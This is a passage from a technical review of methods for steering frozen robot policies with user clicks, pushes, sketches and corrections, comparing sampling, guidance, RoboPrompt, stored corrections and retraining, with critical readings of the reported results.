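Constraint satisfaction, the share of trials in which the robot did something valid whether or not the user wanted it, fell from 90% with random sampling to 73% with stochastic sampling. As the table shows, the robot successfully did the wrong thing in 38 fewer trials per hundred, did the right thing in 21 more, and failed in 17 more. This is a clear improvement for a user who has no use for a bowl in the microwave, but it looks much worse if a failure means a broken bowl.

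The trade-off was most severe with physical correction. The robot switched to the intended skill in 89% of trials but completed it in only 30%, which is below the unsteered rate. Wang, in the MIT EECS article, calls a nudge the most direct way to convey intent, because a click on a flat image loses information about the three-dimensional scene, yet this most informative input gave the worst aligned success of all. The push probably caused this, since it can leave the gripper in a position that no demonstration passed through. Using the push as information for the sampling method, without forcing the arm to follow it exactly, might work better, but the experiment didn't test this.

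The 21-point gain in aligned success reported in the MIT EECS article is a relative increase of about 62%. The baseline is random sampling from the same policy, so the figure measures the benefit of steering over not steering. It doesn't show whether steering works better than retraining the policy or giving the robot a new instruction.

Each interaction also counts as a single attempt in these percentages. According to the article, a user can correct the robot again as soon as it makes a mistake. Repeated clicks could therefore recover some of the 18% of trials in which the robot properly carried out the wrong skill, but they would help less when the robot has dropped something.

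### Computing cost and missing user tests

Stochastic sampling needs more computation because each repetition runs the policy's network again. In the maze, it used 4 steps at each of 10 noise levels, so the network ran 40 times, compared with 10 for guided diffusion. Wang and colleagues list the added computation as a limitation. They propose training a new policy to take the user's input directly and imitate the steered results. This policy would respond faster but would require the training that steering was meant to avoid.

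They also left a user study to future work and don't report the number of trials or participants for the kitchen. The results are good evidence that the sampling methods differ, at least where the gaps are as wide as 32% versus 55%. But they are only weak evidence of how often an untrained person would succeed, because they don't show how well that person would place a click or time a push.

### How strong should guidance be?

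Steering a robot more strongly towards the user's input can make its motion less valid, and later experiments show that steering too strongly can also make it follow the user less well. In *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering*, Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026) had a simulated robot push a T-shaped block around two obstacles that were absent from its training data. They guided a diffusion policy with a formula that penalised entering the obstacles. The score measured how well the block covered its target, and any run that touched an obstacle scored zero.

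With weak guidance, the robot hit an obstacle in 66% of runs and scored 29. Guidance ten times stronger reduced collisions to 6% of runs and raised the score to 64, but another tenfold increase brought collisions back up to 52%. Past a certain strength, the guidance evidently disrupted the motion too much to keep the robot clear of obstacles, which was its only purpose.

More denoising steps made the results less sensitive to guidance strength. With 100 steps instead of 10, the strongest guidance caused violations in only 8% of runs, but computing each control step took about 0.9 seconds instead of 0.09. The best strength also depended on the task. It was a million times larger for moving a can past an obstacle while keeping it upright than for the block, partly because the objectives use different scales. End users can't be expected to find such a number, so a developer has to tune it for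 each task or the software has to adjust it.

*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of the guidance automatically. A vision-language model writes a small program that scores motions for each stage of a task, and the software sets the guidance strength by comparing the current score with the score at the start of the stage. Guidance is strong while the robot is far from meeting the goal and weakens as it gets close, so that the policy controls the delicate final movements. This resembles switching off guidance halfway through denoising, except that the change happens over successive action chunks.

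For diffusion policies, the system also repeats each guided step four times, as stochastic sampling does. It generates a batch of drafts, pushes them apart early so that they cover different options, and periodically copies the high-scoring drafts and discards the low-scoring ones. On a simulated tabletop, it succeeded in 94% of trials that involved moving cubes and 87% of those that involved drawers, doors, buttons and switches.

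Liu and colleagues report that this was 15 to 25 percentage points better than earlier steering methods, including Inference-Time Policy Steering and *DynaGuide* (2025), which predicts the outcome of a motion and compares it with images of wanted and unwanted outcomes. The comparison is unfair to user steering, however, because in their version of Inference-Time Policy Steering, software picked from a fixed set of guidance functions. It failed when the cubes changed position, which a person could have dealt with by clicking on the cube. The newer system's developers acknowledge that its repeated steps and large batches make it slow.

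### Newer ways to stay close to valid motions

Jiang and colleagues tackle the sum-versus-product problem mathematically. Ordinary guidance scores a half-finished draft as if it were the final motion, but they prove that to sample the product exactly, the adjustment at each step must depend on how the motion is likely to turn out. The correct adjustment is proportional to the gradient of log *u*, where *u* is the expected value of e^(−cost) over all the ways the policy might continue from the current point. One version of their method estimates this by simulating 32 or 64 short continuations at every step, and another trains a network to predict it in advance.

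One test on a real arm used a preference about which part of a mug to grasp. Simulating continuations gave 95% success, compared with 90% for a simple pull towards the preferred part and 85% for a guided diffusion policy. The 5-point gap over the simple pull is too small to be strong evidence of an advantage. The difference was larger when the robot had to avoid a slow, steadily moving obstacle while completing its task. Simulating continuations succeeded in 90% of those trials, compared with 40% for a simple push away from the obstacle. Simulation seems to help most when the added objective conflicts with the task, and much less when the two roughly align.

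Chen, Ruan and Kingston adjust the policy's starting noise instead of its motion, so the robot only makes motions that the policy itself generates. Their method applies to policies that turn noise into an action chunk in a single step. The software draws up to 32 sets of starting noise, adjusts each one until the resulting motion meets the constraints, and executes the valid motion whose noise changed least. A penalty keeps the noise close to the size used in training.

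In the block-pushing task, this method scored 69 with no violations and took about 0.03 seconds per step. Choosing the best of 32 samples scored 29 and led to violations in 54% of runs. On a real robot lifting a block past a new obstacle, the method succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for choosing the best sample and 2 without steering. In these tests, the robot could follow an added objective and still produce a valid motion. However, the objectives were exact formulas for obstacles and tilt, and a click defines success much less precisely. If the policy has no motion that satisfies the constraints, the search fails and the robot needs another way to stay safe.

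Another option is to separate the choice of task from the fine adjustment. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026) first uses vision to select a whole motion from several that the policy proposes, such as carrying a pipette to the correct cup. It then adds a little noise to the chosen motion and denoises it again, guided by predicted touch-sensor readings. The cup is already chosen by then, so the guidance only corrects details such as how hard to squeeze. Across three real tasks, the method beat a single-sense version by at least 33% and the unsteered policy by 51%. Both steps rely on learned models, but a user's click could plausibly replace the visual selection.

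Policies that don't use denoising need a different approach. Some vision-language-action models generate a motion as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates words. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), the software inserts tokens derived from the user's input into this sequence, and the policy generates the rest. As with a nudge, the user supplies the beginning of the motion and the policy continues it.

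*Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to everyday user steering. A person or a vision-language model names a rough direction, such as left or down, and the software turns it into a crude straight-line motion. The software then runs the policy's denoising backwards to find the noise that would have produced that motion, and runs the denoising forwards again from that noise. Infinitely small steps would return the original straight line, but with ten steps, small numerical errors shift the result towards motions the policy normally makes. For example, a crude "down" becomes a reach for a nearby bowl.

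Reversal works surprisingly well given that it relies on numerical error, but it doesn't guarantee how far or in which direction the result will shift. Tang and colleagues tested it on 42 simulated tasks that the unsteered policy almost never completed, using directions from a vision-language model. Reversal raised success by at least 10 percentage points on 11 of the tasks. Ranking did so on 3, and a method similar to biased initialization, which starts from a partly noised version of the crude motion, did so on 4.

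People also steered a real robot through six tasks, giving one direction per action chunk. The main result, an average gain of 60 percentage points, came from a small model that chose the starting noise without a person present. This model was trained on ten successful steered runs per task. The steered runs show that people can complete difficult tasks with very coarse directions, but measuring how reliably they can do so would also require counting failed attempts.

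## What a frozen policy cannot do or remember

Most steering methods can only draw on what the policy has learned, so they depend on premise 3, that the policy can often already produce the behaviour the user wants. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same assumption, that a policy "can generate viable actions but struggles with selection". What steering can achieve depends largely on whether the wanted behaviour is common, rare or absent among the policy's samples. Steering also doesn't change the policy, so the robot may well need the same correction again later.

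### Common, rare and absent behaviours

Selecting the best of several sampled motions works if the batch contains the wanted motion. If each sample has probability *p* of being that motion, a batch of *N* contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When a third of the samples head for the sink, as wanted, five samples include the wanted motion about 87% of the time. When only 1% do, five samples include it about 5% of the time, and reaching 90% would take 230 samples. Zhang and Shah use five samples and note that the computation needed to run the policy grows in proportion to the number of samples.

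Five samples can be enough for common behaviours. In *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to plug in Ethernet, USB, SATA and charger connectors, and the policy alone succeeded in 69% of trials. Success rose to 92% when software sampled five motions at each decision and picked one using a score learned from human takeovers. Selection doesn't alter the motions, so the policy could evidently produce good ones in most of the trials it would otherwise have failed. However, the researchers had already fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations of each task, which helped make the right motions common.

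Guidance handles rare behaviours better than selection does, at least in theory. Suppose it samples exactly from the product of the policy's distribution and a preference of the form e^(−βξ), where ξ is the objective function and β is the strength of the guidance. To raise a motion's probability from 1% to 50%, the preference must weight it 99 times as heavily as the alternatives, which takes a gap of ln 99 ≈ 4.6 in βξ. For a motion ten times rarer, the gap rises only to 6.9, while selection needs ten times as many samples. In practice, the policy learned the rare motion from few examples, so it denoises that motion less reliably, and stronger guidance can distort it further.

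In *DynaGuide*, researchers trained a diffusion policy to operate a simulated desk but removed 99% of the demonstrations of turning on the desk's switch. With guidance, the robot still turned the switch on in 40% of trials, more often than when software picked the best of five samples. It helped that the policy kept its demonstrations of turning the switch off, which probably taught it to reach for the switch, and that the model supplying the guidance had learned from a larger set of recordings.

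Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026), in *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, looked for motions that were less typical than 90% of a policy's ordinary samples but not so unusual as to be unrecoverable. Ordinary sampling produced such motions 5% of the time. Their method, which guides a batch of draft motions and then resamples the batch to correct for errors in the guidance, raised this to 59%. The researchers did not use these motions as sampled, but repaired them with an optimiser that tried out variations. Retraining the policy on the repaired motions that completed the task then made the rare behaviour common.

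The chance that the policy samples a given behaviour also changes during a run. *DynaGuide* found that when the gripper is close to an object, the policy may sample only motions that use that object, so it is hard to avoid the object by choosing among the samples. A user who wants the sink is therefore more likely to get it by clicking before the arm reaches the microwave door.

If a policy lacks a behaviour, drawing more samples doesn't help and guidance has nothing sound to amplify. *DynaGuide* tested this with a policy that had learned from about 2,000 demonstrations of putting a cup on a saucer. The researchers steered it towards a computer mouse, using a prediction model whose training included 3,648 recordings of mouse handling. The robot went for the mouse twice as often as before, though it still preferred the mug. Only the reaching carried over from cups to mice, and the researchers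 counted an attempted grasp as a success because they did not expect the policy to manage a real one.

Users can also find it hard to tell when the policy has never learned the behaviour they want. Wang and colleagues show in a toy example that stochastic sampling settles on the learned behaviour nearest to the point the user clicked. The user therefore sees a competent motion towards the wrong thing and may keep clicking, unless the robot can detect that it lacks the skill.

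### How many failures could steering reach?

Kwon and colleagues offer some evidence on how often premise 3 holds. They ran two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks that were not in the models' fine-tuning data, and one person labelled every instruction that led to at least one failure.

| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading a relative description, such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
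| Taking the wrong object although the instruction named the right one | 25% | 22% |
| Reaching the right target but moving too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Finishing the first step and abandoning the second | 5% | 7% |

In about 72% of the failing instructions for each model, the robot went to the wrong object or place. A robot that can pick up one bowl can probably pick up the identical bowl beside it, so a click might have fixed many of these failures. Kwon and colleagues did not test clicks, and some of the right motions may have been too rare to select, so 72% is better read as an upper limit on the share that clicks could have fixed. The percentages count instructions rather than trials, so they don't measure how often a user would encounter each problem.

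Pointing out the target doesn't correct errors of distance or force, because the robot already has the right target. Clicking on a bowl doesn't help when the gripper is closing two centimetres above it. If the policy makes the same error every time, the correct grasp is rare or absent among its samples, even though it differs only slightly from the grasp the robot attempts.

### RoboPrompt: drafting the motion outside the policy

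Pan and colleagues argue that genuine steering has to go beyond the range of actions a policy already produces. RoboPrompt, which Zou and colleagues presented in October 2026, does this by adding a second model, which they call a translator. The translator turns the user's input into a complete draft motion, and the frozen base policy then partly rewrites that draft.

The translator is a small vision-language-action model with 0.77 billion parameters. A user draws a path on the camera image, marks a target point, or gives a rough direction. For a drawing, the translator receives the marked image and a second image containing only the mark, so that scene details don't dilute the mark. It receives a direction as text. The translator returns an action chunk that includes the depth, rotation and timing missing from the user's input.

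Software generated the prompts for training the translator, so nobody had to draw sketches. The researchers recorded 500 trajectories of a robot moving without a set task, and the software worked out which prompt a user could have given to request each motion. It projected the gripper's path over the next action chunk onto the camera image. The path became a sketch, its end a target point, and the total displacement a direction. The software also shifted and rescaled these prompts at random, because people draw imprecisely.

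To combine the draft *a* with the base policy, RoboPrompt mixes it with random noise ε:

*z* = (1 − γ)*a* + γε

The base policy then denoises *z* from noise level γ down to zero. At γ = 0 there is no noise to remove, so the robot carries out the draft unchanged. At γ = 1 noise has completely replaced the draft, so the result is an ordinary sample from the base policy. At values in between, the noise blurs the draft's details but preserves some of its overall direction, and the policy fills in the details from its training. Biased initialization is similar but starts from the bare click or sketch instead of a motion the arm could already perform.

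A sketch often covers more than one action chunk, so RoboPrompt raises γ each time the policy plans a new one:

γ = min(*k*₀ + *m*Δ*k*, *N*)/*N*

Here *N* is the number of denoising steps, *m* counts the chunks since the user's input, *k*₀ sets the starting level and Δ*k* sets the increase per chunk. With illustrative values of *N* = 10, *k*₀ = 2 and Δ*k* = 2, γ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 per chunk until it reaches 1. The robot follows the sketch closely at first, and the policy is back in control by the fifth chunk. The low starting value lets the robot make a motion that the policy would rarely sample. The policy takes over again once the arm has reached a place from which the policy can finish the task.

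Simple noise-mixing does not hand over control smoothly, because even a few denoising steps can change the draft a great deal. Zou and colleagues therefore use flow reversal to recover the noise behind the draft, and combine it with fresh noise:

ε_mix = √(1 − ρ²) ε_rev + ρε

With ρ = 0, the draft stays mostly unchanged and the policy improves it too little. With ρ = 1, the formula gives plain random noise again. The square root keeps the total noise constant as ρ changes. Mixing the two made the robot's motion shift almost evenly from the draft to the policy's own behaviour as γ rose.

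### What RoboPrompt achieved

Zou and colleagues tested three base policies on the bread task: a diffusion policy, the vision-language-action model π0.5, and FastWAM, a world-action model (a policy that links predicting future images to choosing actions). Users steered each policy towards the left toaster slot, the right slot and the pot.

| Base policy | Task progress, unsteered | Task progress, steered (left / right / pot) | Corrections per episode (left / right / pot) | Prompt alignment |
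|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59.6% | 77.5% / 72.4% / 89.8% | 2.50 / 2.95 / 2.35 | 99.4% |
| Diffusion policy | 46.5% | 71.3% / 64.8% / 58.0% | 4.80 / 3.45 / 4.40 | 97.1% |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 57.4% / 62.3% / 52.3% | 3.15 / 3.10 / 2.65 | 100% |

Prompt alignment is the share of corrections after which the robot moved in the direction the user indicated. This is much easier to achieve than aligned success, because a robot can follow every correction and still drop the bread. FastWAM followed every correction, yet its average progress when steered was only 57%. The translator got the arm to go where the user pointed, but much of the remaining difficulty was in precise grasping and inserting, which still depended on the base policy.

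The average gain in progress was 20 percentage points for π0.5, 18 for the diffusion policy and 11 for FastWAM. The true gains may be somewhat larger. The paper gives one unsteered figure per policy, and an unsteered robot could head for any of the three destinations, so that figure may include progress towards places a user had not asked for.

The bread task does not show whether RoboPrompt can add a behaviour that a policy lacks, since each policy had already learned all three destinations. In a task that comes closer to testing this, the researchers trained π0.5 to push a ball across an uneven platform to a flag, with 20 demonstrations for each of five layouts, and then tested it on a sixth. Steering allowed the robot to complete the task on the new layout, although it had already learned to push the ball and only the route was new. A sketch can probably guide a robot along an unfamiliar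 path more easily than it can teach an unfamiliar grasp. Zou and colleagues say that their method does not yet support hands with several fingers.

RoboPrompt also shifts some of the training to the translator, which learned from 500 trajectories on the same kind of robot used in the tests. That is more than the 138 demonstrations used to teach the policies all three bread destinations. But the trajectories did not have to show any particular task, and a single translator served all three policies. A manufacturer could therefore train one translator for each type of robot and spread the cost over every owner and task. Zou and colleagues leave to future work a translator that works across a broader range of tasks without further training.

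### Replaying a correction

None of this lets the policy remember past guidance, and *DynaGuide* leaves remembering it and applying it to new tasks as future work. The simplest remedy is to save the correction and reuse it, as Kwon and colleagues do with CorrectVLA, which takes a one-sentence correction from the user. CorrectVLA turns "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a downward push that builds up and fades within that second. "More" means between 50% and 80% of the largest step the controller allows.

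The researchers moved the base of a real robot arm so that π0.5 kept missing its grasps. The policy then succeeded in 10 of 30 pick-and-place trials in each of two conditions with familiar objects. For each failing run of ten trials, the researchers spent 40 to 80 seconds writing one correction, then replayed it on every trial in that run. Success rose to 30 out of 30 in both conditions, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, because the robot completed at most one step of either task and no single correction could complete the remaining steps.

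A replayed push can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. If the policy fails in a fraction *f* of runs, the replay rescues a fraction ρ of those failures and breaks a fraction β of the successes, the change in success rate is

Δ = *f*ρ − (1 − *f*)β

In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, the policy failed in 9 of 50 runs. Replaying the correction on all 50 turned 5 failures into successes but 8 successes into failures, a net loss of 3 successes. At those rates, replaying would help only if the policy failed more than about 26% of the time. It therefore suits a robot that keeps making the same mistake, such as one whose base has moved, rather than one that errs occasionally. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, and an ordinary user might judge the size and timing of a push less well.

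Kwon and colleagues say plainly that the robot learns nothing from the sentence. Each new task or change of setting needs a new one.

### Storing the reason for a correction

A correction can carry over to new situations if the system records why the person stepped in. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, ask the person to take over, fix the problem and describe the correction in words, such as keeping a mug upright while placing it on a plate. A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects and writes a short program with the form

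cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how badly a motion breaks the rule, and the task term, weighted by λ, favours motions that still make progress. The software then checks the program against the recording. The cost must be higher just before the takeover than during it, and the rule must trigger at least once before the takeover. If a check fails, the model revises the program.

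In a new scene, the model finds the same objects, and the software checks for the rule's trigger. It then predicts the results of several sampled motions and executes the one with the best score. The policy stays frozen. On a simulated coffee-mug task, this reached 84% success after eight corrections, compared with 28% for retraining on at least as many. Retraining on a handful of corrections helped in the original scene, but the gains did not carry over to new object positions or new rooms. In three real tasks, stored rules raised average task progress from 35.1% to 61.0%.

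These results are encouraging for lasting corrections, though the simulated ones probably overstate how well the method works, because the software used the simulator's own physics to predict each motion. On the real robot, it had to use a simpler prediction. The rules can only describe where things are, so they can't specify how hard to squeeze, and they can't supply a missing skill. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among a limited set of samples cannot guarantee recovery if none is a good correction. They can widen the choice by adding simple movements along fixed directions.

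### Training a preference model beside the policy

PreferenceFlow stores corrections in a learned model instead of explicit rules. When a person takes over, the software compares ten of the person's actions, about a third of a second of movement, with ten actions that the policy would have taken from the same starting point. It assumes that the person's actions are better. A preference model learns a score *F* for each possible motion, and its estimate of the chance that the human motion is the preferred one (leaving out a scaling constant) is

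P = 1/(1 + exp(*F*(robot) − *F*(human)))

Training raises this probability across the recorded pairs. During later runs, the gradient of *F* nudges each denoising step towards motions that score higher. Two training terms keep the guidance moderate. One penalises very steep gradients, and the other pushes the gradient towards zero near expert demonstrations, where the robot needs no correction. At the same guidance strength, removing the first term cut success to 15% and removing the second cut it to 5%, so a preference model without such terms could easily make the robot perform worse.

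With 50 episodes of human intervention per task, mean success on the four insertion tasks rose from 69% to 90.5%. Each episode contained only about two to five seconds of human control. The first ten episodes per task raised success to 78.5%, and the last ten added just 1.5 percentage points. Randomising which motion in each pair counted as better reduced success to 63.5%, so the gain came from the content of the corrections.

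Ordinary fine-tuning on the same interventions succeeded in 169 of 200 trials (84.5%), compared with 181 for the model beside the policy. Chance may explain some of the difference, but adding the model worked at least about as well as changing all of the policy's parameters. FlowDAgger, the method from Murray and colleagues that learns to choose the starting noise, reached 78.5%, but it could use only takeovers that lasted at least 50 consecutive actions.

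This is good evidence that corrections can last without changes to the base policy, but weaker evidence that users can avoid retraining. Tang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of π0.5 on 50 expert demonstrations per task before freezing it, and trained a separate preference model for each task. They also note that the base policy must first reach a position from which a small correction can complete the task.

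### Retraining on corrections

Zou and colleagues make corrections last by retraining the policy on steered runs. Software first discards successful runs that look too different from expert demonstrations or take too long. After each round of retraining, users steer the new version.

In one test, the researchers retrained π0.5 on three tasks: inserting bread into a toaster's right slot, hanging up a cup and pushing a ball. After two or three rounds of retraining, average corrections per episode fell from 2.86 to 1.60. In another test, they retrained all three base policies on the bread task alone. Corrections fell from 2.60 to 0.47 per episode, and the average success rate rose by 21.3%.

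Retraining on 20 randomly chosen successful runs gave less progress on all three tasks than retraining on 20 filtered runs, and it made the robot's movements more jittery. A steered run can succeed and still contain hesitations, repeated grasps and detours that a policy will imitate. The experiments did not compare steered runs with an equal number of ordinary demonstrations, so it is unclear whether steering produces better training data or just data that is easier to collect.

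Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *ChairNav* with an electric wheelchair that drives itself along pavements. The user can take over with the joystick at any time. Over five drives totalling about five hours, one user took over 1,117 times, roughly once every 16 seconds, and drove manually for 29 minutes in total. The researchers set aside 121 of these takeovers for testing and trained on the rest.

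People take over only after something has begun to go wrong, so the user's actions come too late to show what the wheelchair should have done. For the four seconds before each takeover, the software therefore draws a smooth path from the wheelchair's position at the time to the route the user's correction pointed to. The model is then trained to prefer that path over its earlier prediction. On a 1.61-kilometre route, takeovers fell from 55 to 28.

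These figures come from one recorded trial of each version with a single user. The share of time under autonomous control rose only slightly, from 91.8% to 93.4%. Most of the improvement came from corrections to the left, which fell from 38 to 15, while corrections to the right stayed at 12. This could mean that the wheelchair had learned where its user likes to drive, or that retraining had removed a tendency to drift to one side. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers reflect both users' preferences and their corrections of faults. Either way, retraining reduced how often the user had to step in on this route.

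### Is steering mainly a way to collect training data?

Zou and colleagues present steering partly as a way out of a circular problem. Robots fail because they lack varied data from real use, and they lack that data because few people use robots that fail. If users can steer a robot past its failures, they get the task done and also record how to do it. The recordings come from situations where the policy fails, which engineers would have trouble predicting.

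On this view, retraining is part of the plan and steering cannot replace it. The results support this for skills that a robot will need repeatedly. Users of RoboPrompt and the wheelchair had less to correct after retraining, whereas a frozen policy would have kept needing the same amount of help. The claim that retraining is unnecessary holds only in a narrower form. A user doesn't need to retrain the policy to get the bowl into the sink today, and *OopsieRecover* and *PreferenceFlow* show that some corrections can last without changes to the base policy. But the corrections have to be stored somewhere, and in *PreferenceFlow* that meant training another model.

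Users are also not the only possible source of corrective data. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) has a coding agent run a policy in simulation, compare its failed and successful attempts, and construct corrective demonstrations for further training. The stated aim is to rely less on human corrections. If this works well, manufacturers may not need owners to show a robot how to stop dropping bowls, but they would still need owners to say where the bowls go, since no simulation contains that information. The value of steering as a way to collect data may therefore shift towards preferences, which are only part of what users correct today.

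Treating every correction as training data is also a problem, because some corrections are meant to apply only once. A user who sends the bowl to the sink because the microwave is dirty would not want the robot to avoid the microwave from then on. A frozen policy handles this well because it does not retain the correction. A retrained policy could learn to keep avoiding the microwave, and undoing that may be harder than deleting a stored sentence or rule. Kwon and colleagues apply a correction to a whole task, and Bahety and colleagues have the person assign each correction to a category. In a home, the robot would also need to determine whether the user means "this time" or "from now on", which a click on the sink does not indicate.

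## Whether a correction shows what the user wants

A robot is carrying a cup of coffee across a table. Its usual path runs along the right side, above an open laptop, and the user pushes the arm to the left. The user may want the robot to avoid this laptop, avoid all electronics whenever it carries liquid, keep to the left of the table, or slow down. Any of these wishes could produce the same push, but they call for different motions later.

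| What the user meant | Coffee, laptop now on the left | Coffee, phone where the laptop was | Dry spoon, laptop in its old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid this laptop | Passes on the right | Passes over the phone | Goes around the laptop |
| Avoid electronics when carrying liquid | Passes on the right | Goes around the phone | Passes over the laptop |
| Keep to the left | Passes over the laptop | Passes left of the phone | Passes left of the laptop |
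| Slow down | Passes on the right, slowly | Passes over the phone, slowly | Passes over the laptop, slowly |

If a user corrects the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop and the software wrongly infers "keep to the left", the robot will carry coffee over the laptop when someone moves the laptop to the left side.

Premise 4 is that a simple input is enough to select the behaviour the user wants. In this example, the push is enough for the current run, because the cup misses the laptop under every interpretation of the push except "slow down". But the push does not determine what the robot should do next time. This matters a great deal if the software stores the correction as a rule or trains a model on it, but little if it discards the correction after the run. The ambiguity can also matter within a run, for instance if a phone lies further along the same table.

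### What each kind of input leaves out

Other inputs leave out different information. A click on the far side of the table gives a destination but no path, so the robot could reach it by carrying the cup over the laptop. A line drawn on the camera image shows a path without its depth, so from the front, a cup passing just above the keyboard and one passing behind the screen can follow the same line. A depth camera doesn't resolve this, because it measures the distance to the nearest surface and the cup travels through empty air.

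A push on a robot's arm gives a direction in three dimensions but no reason. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" gives the reason, but not which side of the laptop to pass on or how many centimetres to leave. A user who pushes the arm and also says why therefore makes most of what they want clear, but not whether the robot should protect a nearby phone too. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines several kinds of physical teaching in one learning method, whereas most earlier work relied on a single kind.

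### Learning an objective from a push

People have been able to push some robots safely for decades, but these robots usually treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way, then returned to its original path, so the person had to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that people push a robot because its objective is wrong, and that the robot should use the push to correct it during the task.

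Their robot had no neural-network policy. It planned each motion ξ to maximise a score θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists measurable features of the motion, such as its distance from the laptop, and θ gives the weight of each feature. When someone pushed the arm, the software bent the planned motion ξ_R smoothly in the direction of the push to estimate the motion the person wanted, ξ_H. It then updated the weights:

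θ_new = θ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Here α sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the push bends the robot's path further from the laptop than it had planned, the robot increases the weight on laptop distance and plans the rest of its path with the new weight.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with three 15-second motions: keeping a cup upright, carrying it close to the table and steering clear of a laptop. In all three, people spent less time and effort pushing the robot that learned than one that returned to its original path. The researchers had chosen the desired motion and shown it to the participants, so the study measured how well people could convey a known goal.

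The method also learned things that people had not meant to teach, because it is hard to change only one aspect of a seven-jointed arm's motion by pushing it. In an invented example, a push raises the motion's score for laptop distance by 0.4 but tilts the cup, lowering its score for uprightness by 0.2. With α = 1, the formula adds 0.4 to the laptop weight and subtracts 0.2 from the uprightness weight. The robot then avoids the laptop but is more likely to spill the coffee.

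To address this, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), by the same group, proposes updating only the feature the person was probably trying to change. In the example, the laptop weight would rise and the uprightness weight would stay the same. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) selects the feature most correlated with the correction. Updating one feature suits a push with one purpose, but a user who wants the cup both lower and further from the laptop may have to push twice.

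Choosing one feature works only if the right one is on the list, and the 2017 method assumed that it was. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) describes how, in the laptop example, a robot with no suitable feature for distance to objects attributes the push to some other feature, which hinders its learning. It might infer that the user wants it to keep to the left. The paper builds on a more cautious approach, in which the robot updates its objective only when it is confident in its interpretation of the correction.

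Later pushes can also help explain earlier ones. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) has the robot interpret connected corrections together rather than separately. If the user pushes the cup left to avoid the laptop and then right to avoid a phone, "keep to the left" no longer fits and "avoid electronics" becomes more likely. However, the user has to correct the robot twice to provide that evidence.

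### Can people tell the robot what went wrong?

People are bad at identifying which feature a robot got wrong, so asking them directly may not help. In a pilot study by Peng and colleagues, five people watched a simulated arm fail at moving objects and tried to name the properties that mattered. None did better than chance. Two listed too many properties because they weren't sure how each one affected the robot.

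The main method of Peng and colleagues shows the user a counterfactual, a version of the same scene in which the robot would have succeeded. Suppose a robot learned to go around silver laptops and has now carried coffee over a black one. The user demonstrates the right path once. The software then edits the image of the scene, changing colours and shapes or removing objects, and runs the policy on each edited image. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy's actions match the demonstration at every step. Here that edit would turn the laptop silver.

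The user sees the two runs and says whether the laptop's colour should matter. If it shouldn't, the software copies the demonstration with laptops of every available colour and fine-tunes the policy on the copies. With that answer, the software can apply a single demonstrated path to laptops the robot has never seen.

Twenty people tried this in three simulated settings, giving 240 responses across 12 tasks. They identified the cause of failure significantly more accurately with counterfactuals than from the robot's behaviour alone. The improvement was largest in the setting with the most possible causes, which had 29 shapes and 81 colours. When the assigned goal depended on a property, such as colour in a task to fetch the blue object, people correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time, so they were not dismissing every difference as irrelevant.

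These results depended on successful demonstrations that came from software instead of the participants, and on the system having a list of properties and a tool that could edit them. In a cluttered kitchen, the cause might not be on the list, and trying every combination of edits would take too long.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot name the feature it needs help with. Their method starts with how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If someone always holds the cup upright but moves it past the laptop at widely varying distances, they probably paid attention to the tilt. The varying distance could mean that they don't care about the laptop or that they were too busy with the cup to think about it, and the demonstrations alone can't show which.

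The software judges how much variation is unusual by comparing each feature's variance with its variance in simulated demonstrations, which are generated either to pursue the feature or to ignore it. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then names a feature using a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When the software learns from these, it gives more weight to what they show about the named feature and less to the others.

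Twelve people taught a real robot arm in three ways: without guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing the explanation. On a scale where possible motions range from 0 to 1, the explanation improved the learned objective by 0.021 on average. The objective got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot. The gain is small, and most of it came from the weighting. Without the weighting, even demonstrations given after the explanation made the objective worse, by 0.017. When the weighting was applied to all three conditions, their differences were no longer significant.

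The explanation still changed what people did. Nearly everyone who received one concentrated on the feature it named, whereas those who had watched the robot often picked the wrong feature, much as in the pilot by Peng and colleagues. But the explanations in this study always named the right feature by design. A robot that named the wrong one would draw the user's attention away from the real problem. The explanations also didn't significantly reduce workload. Only five of the twelve participants preferred them, and another five preferred watching the robot, some because it gave them a concrete path to fix.

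### Working out the reason from a sentence

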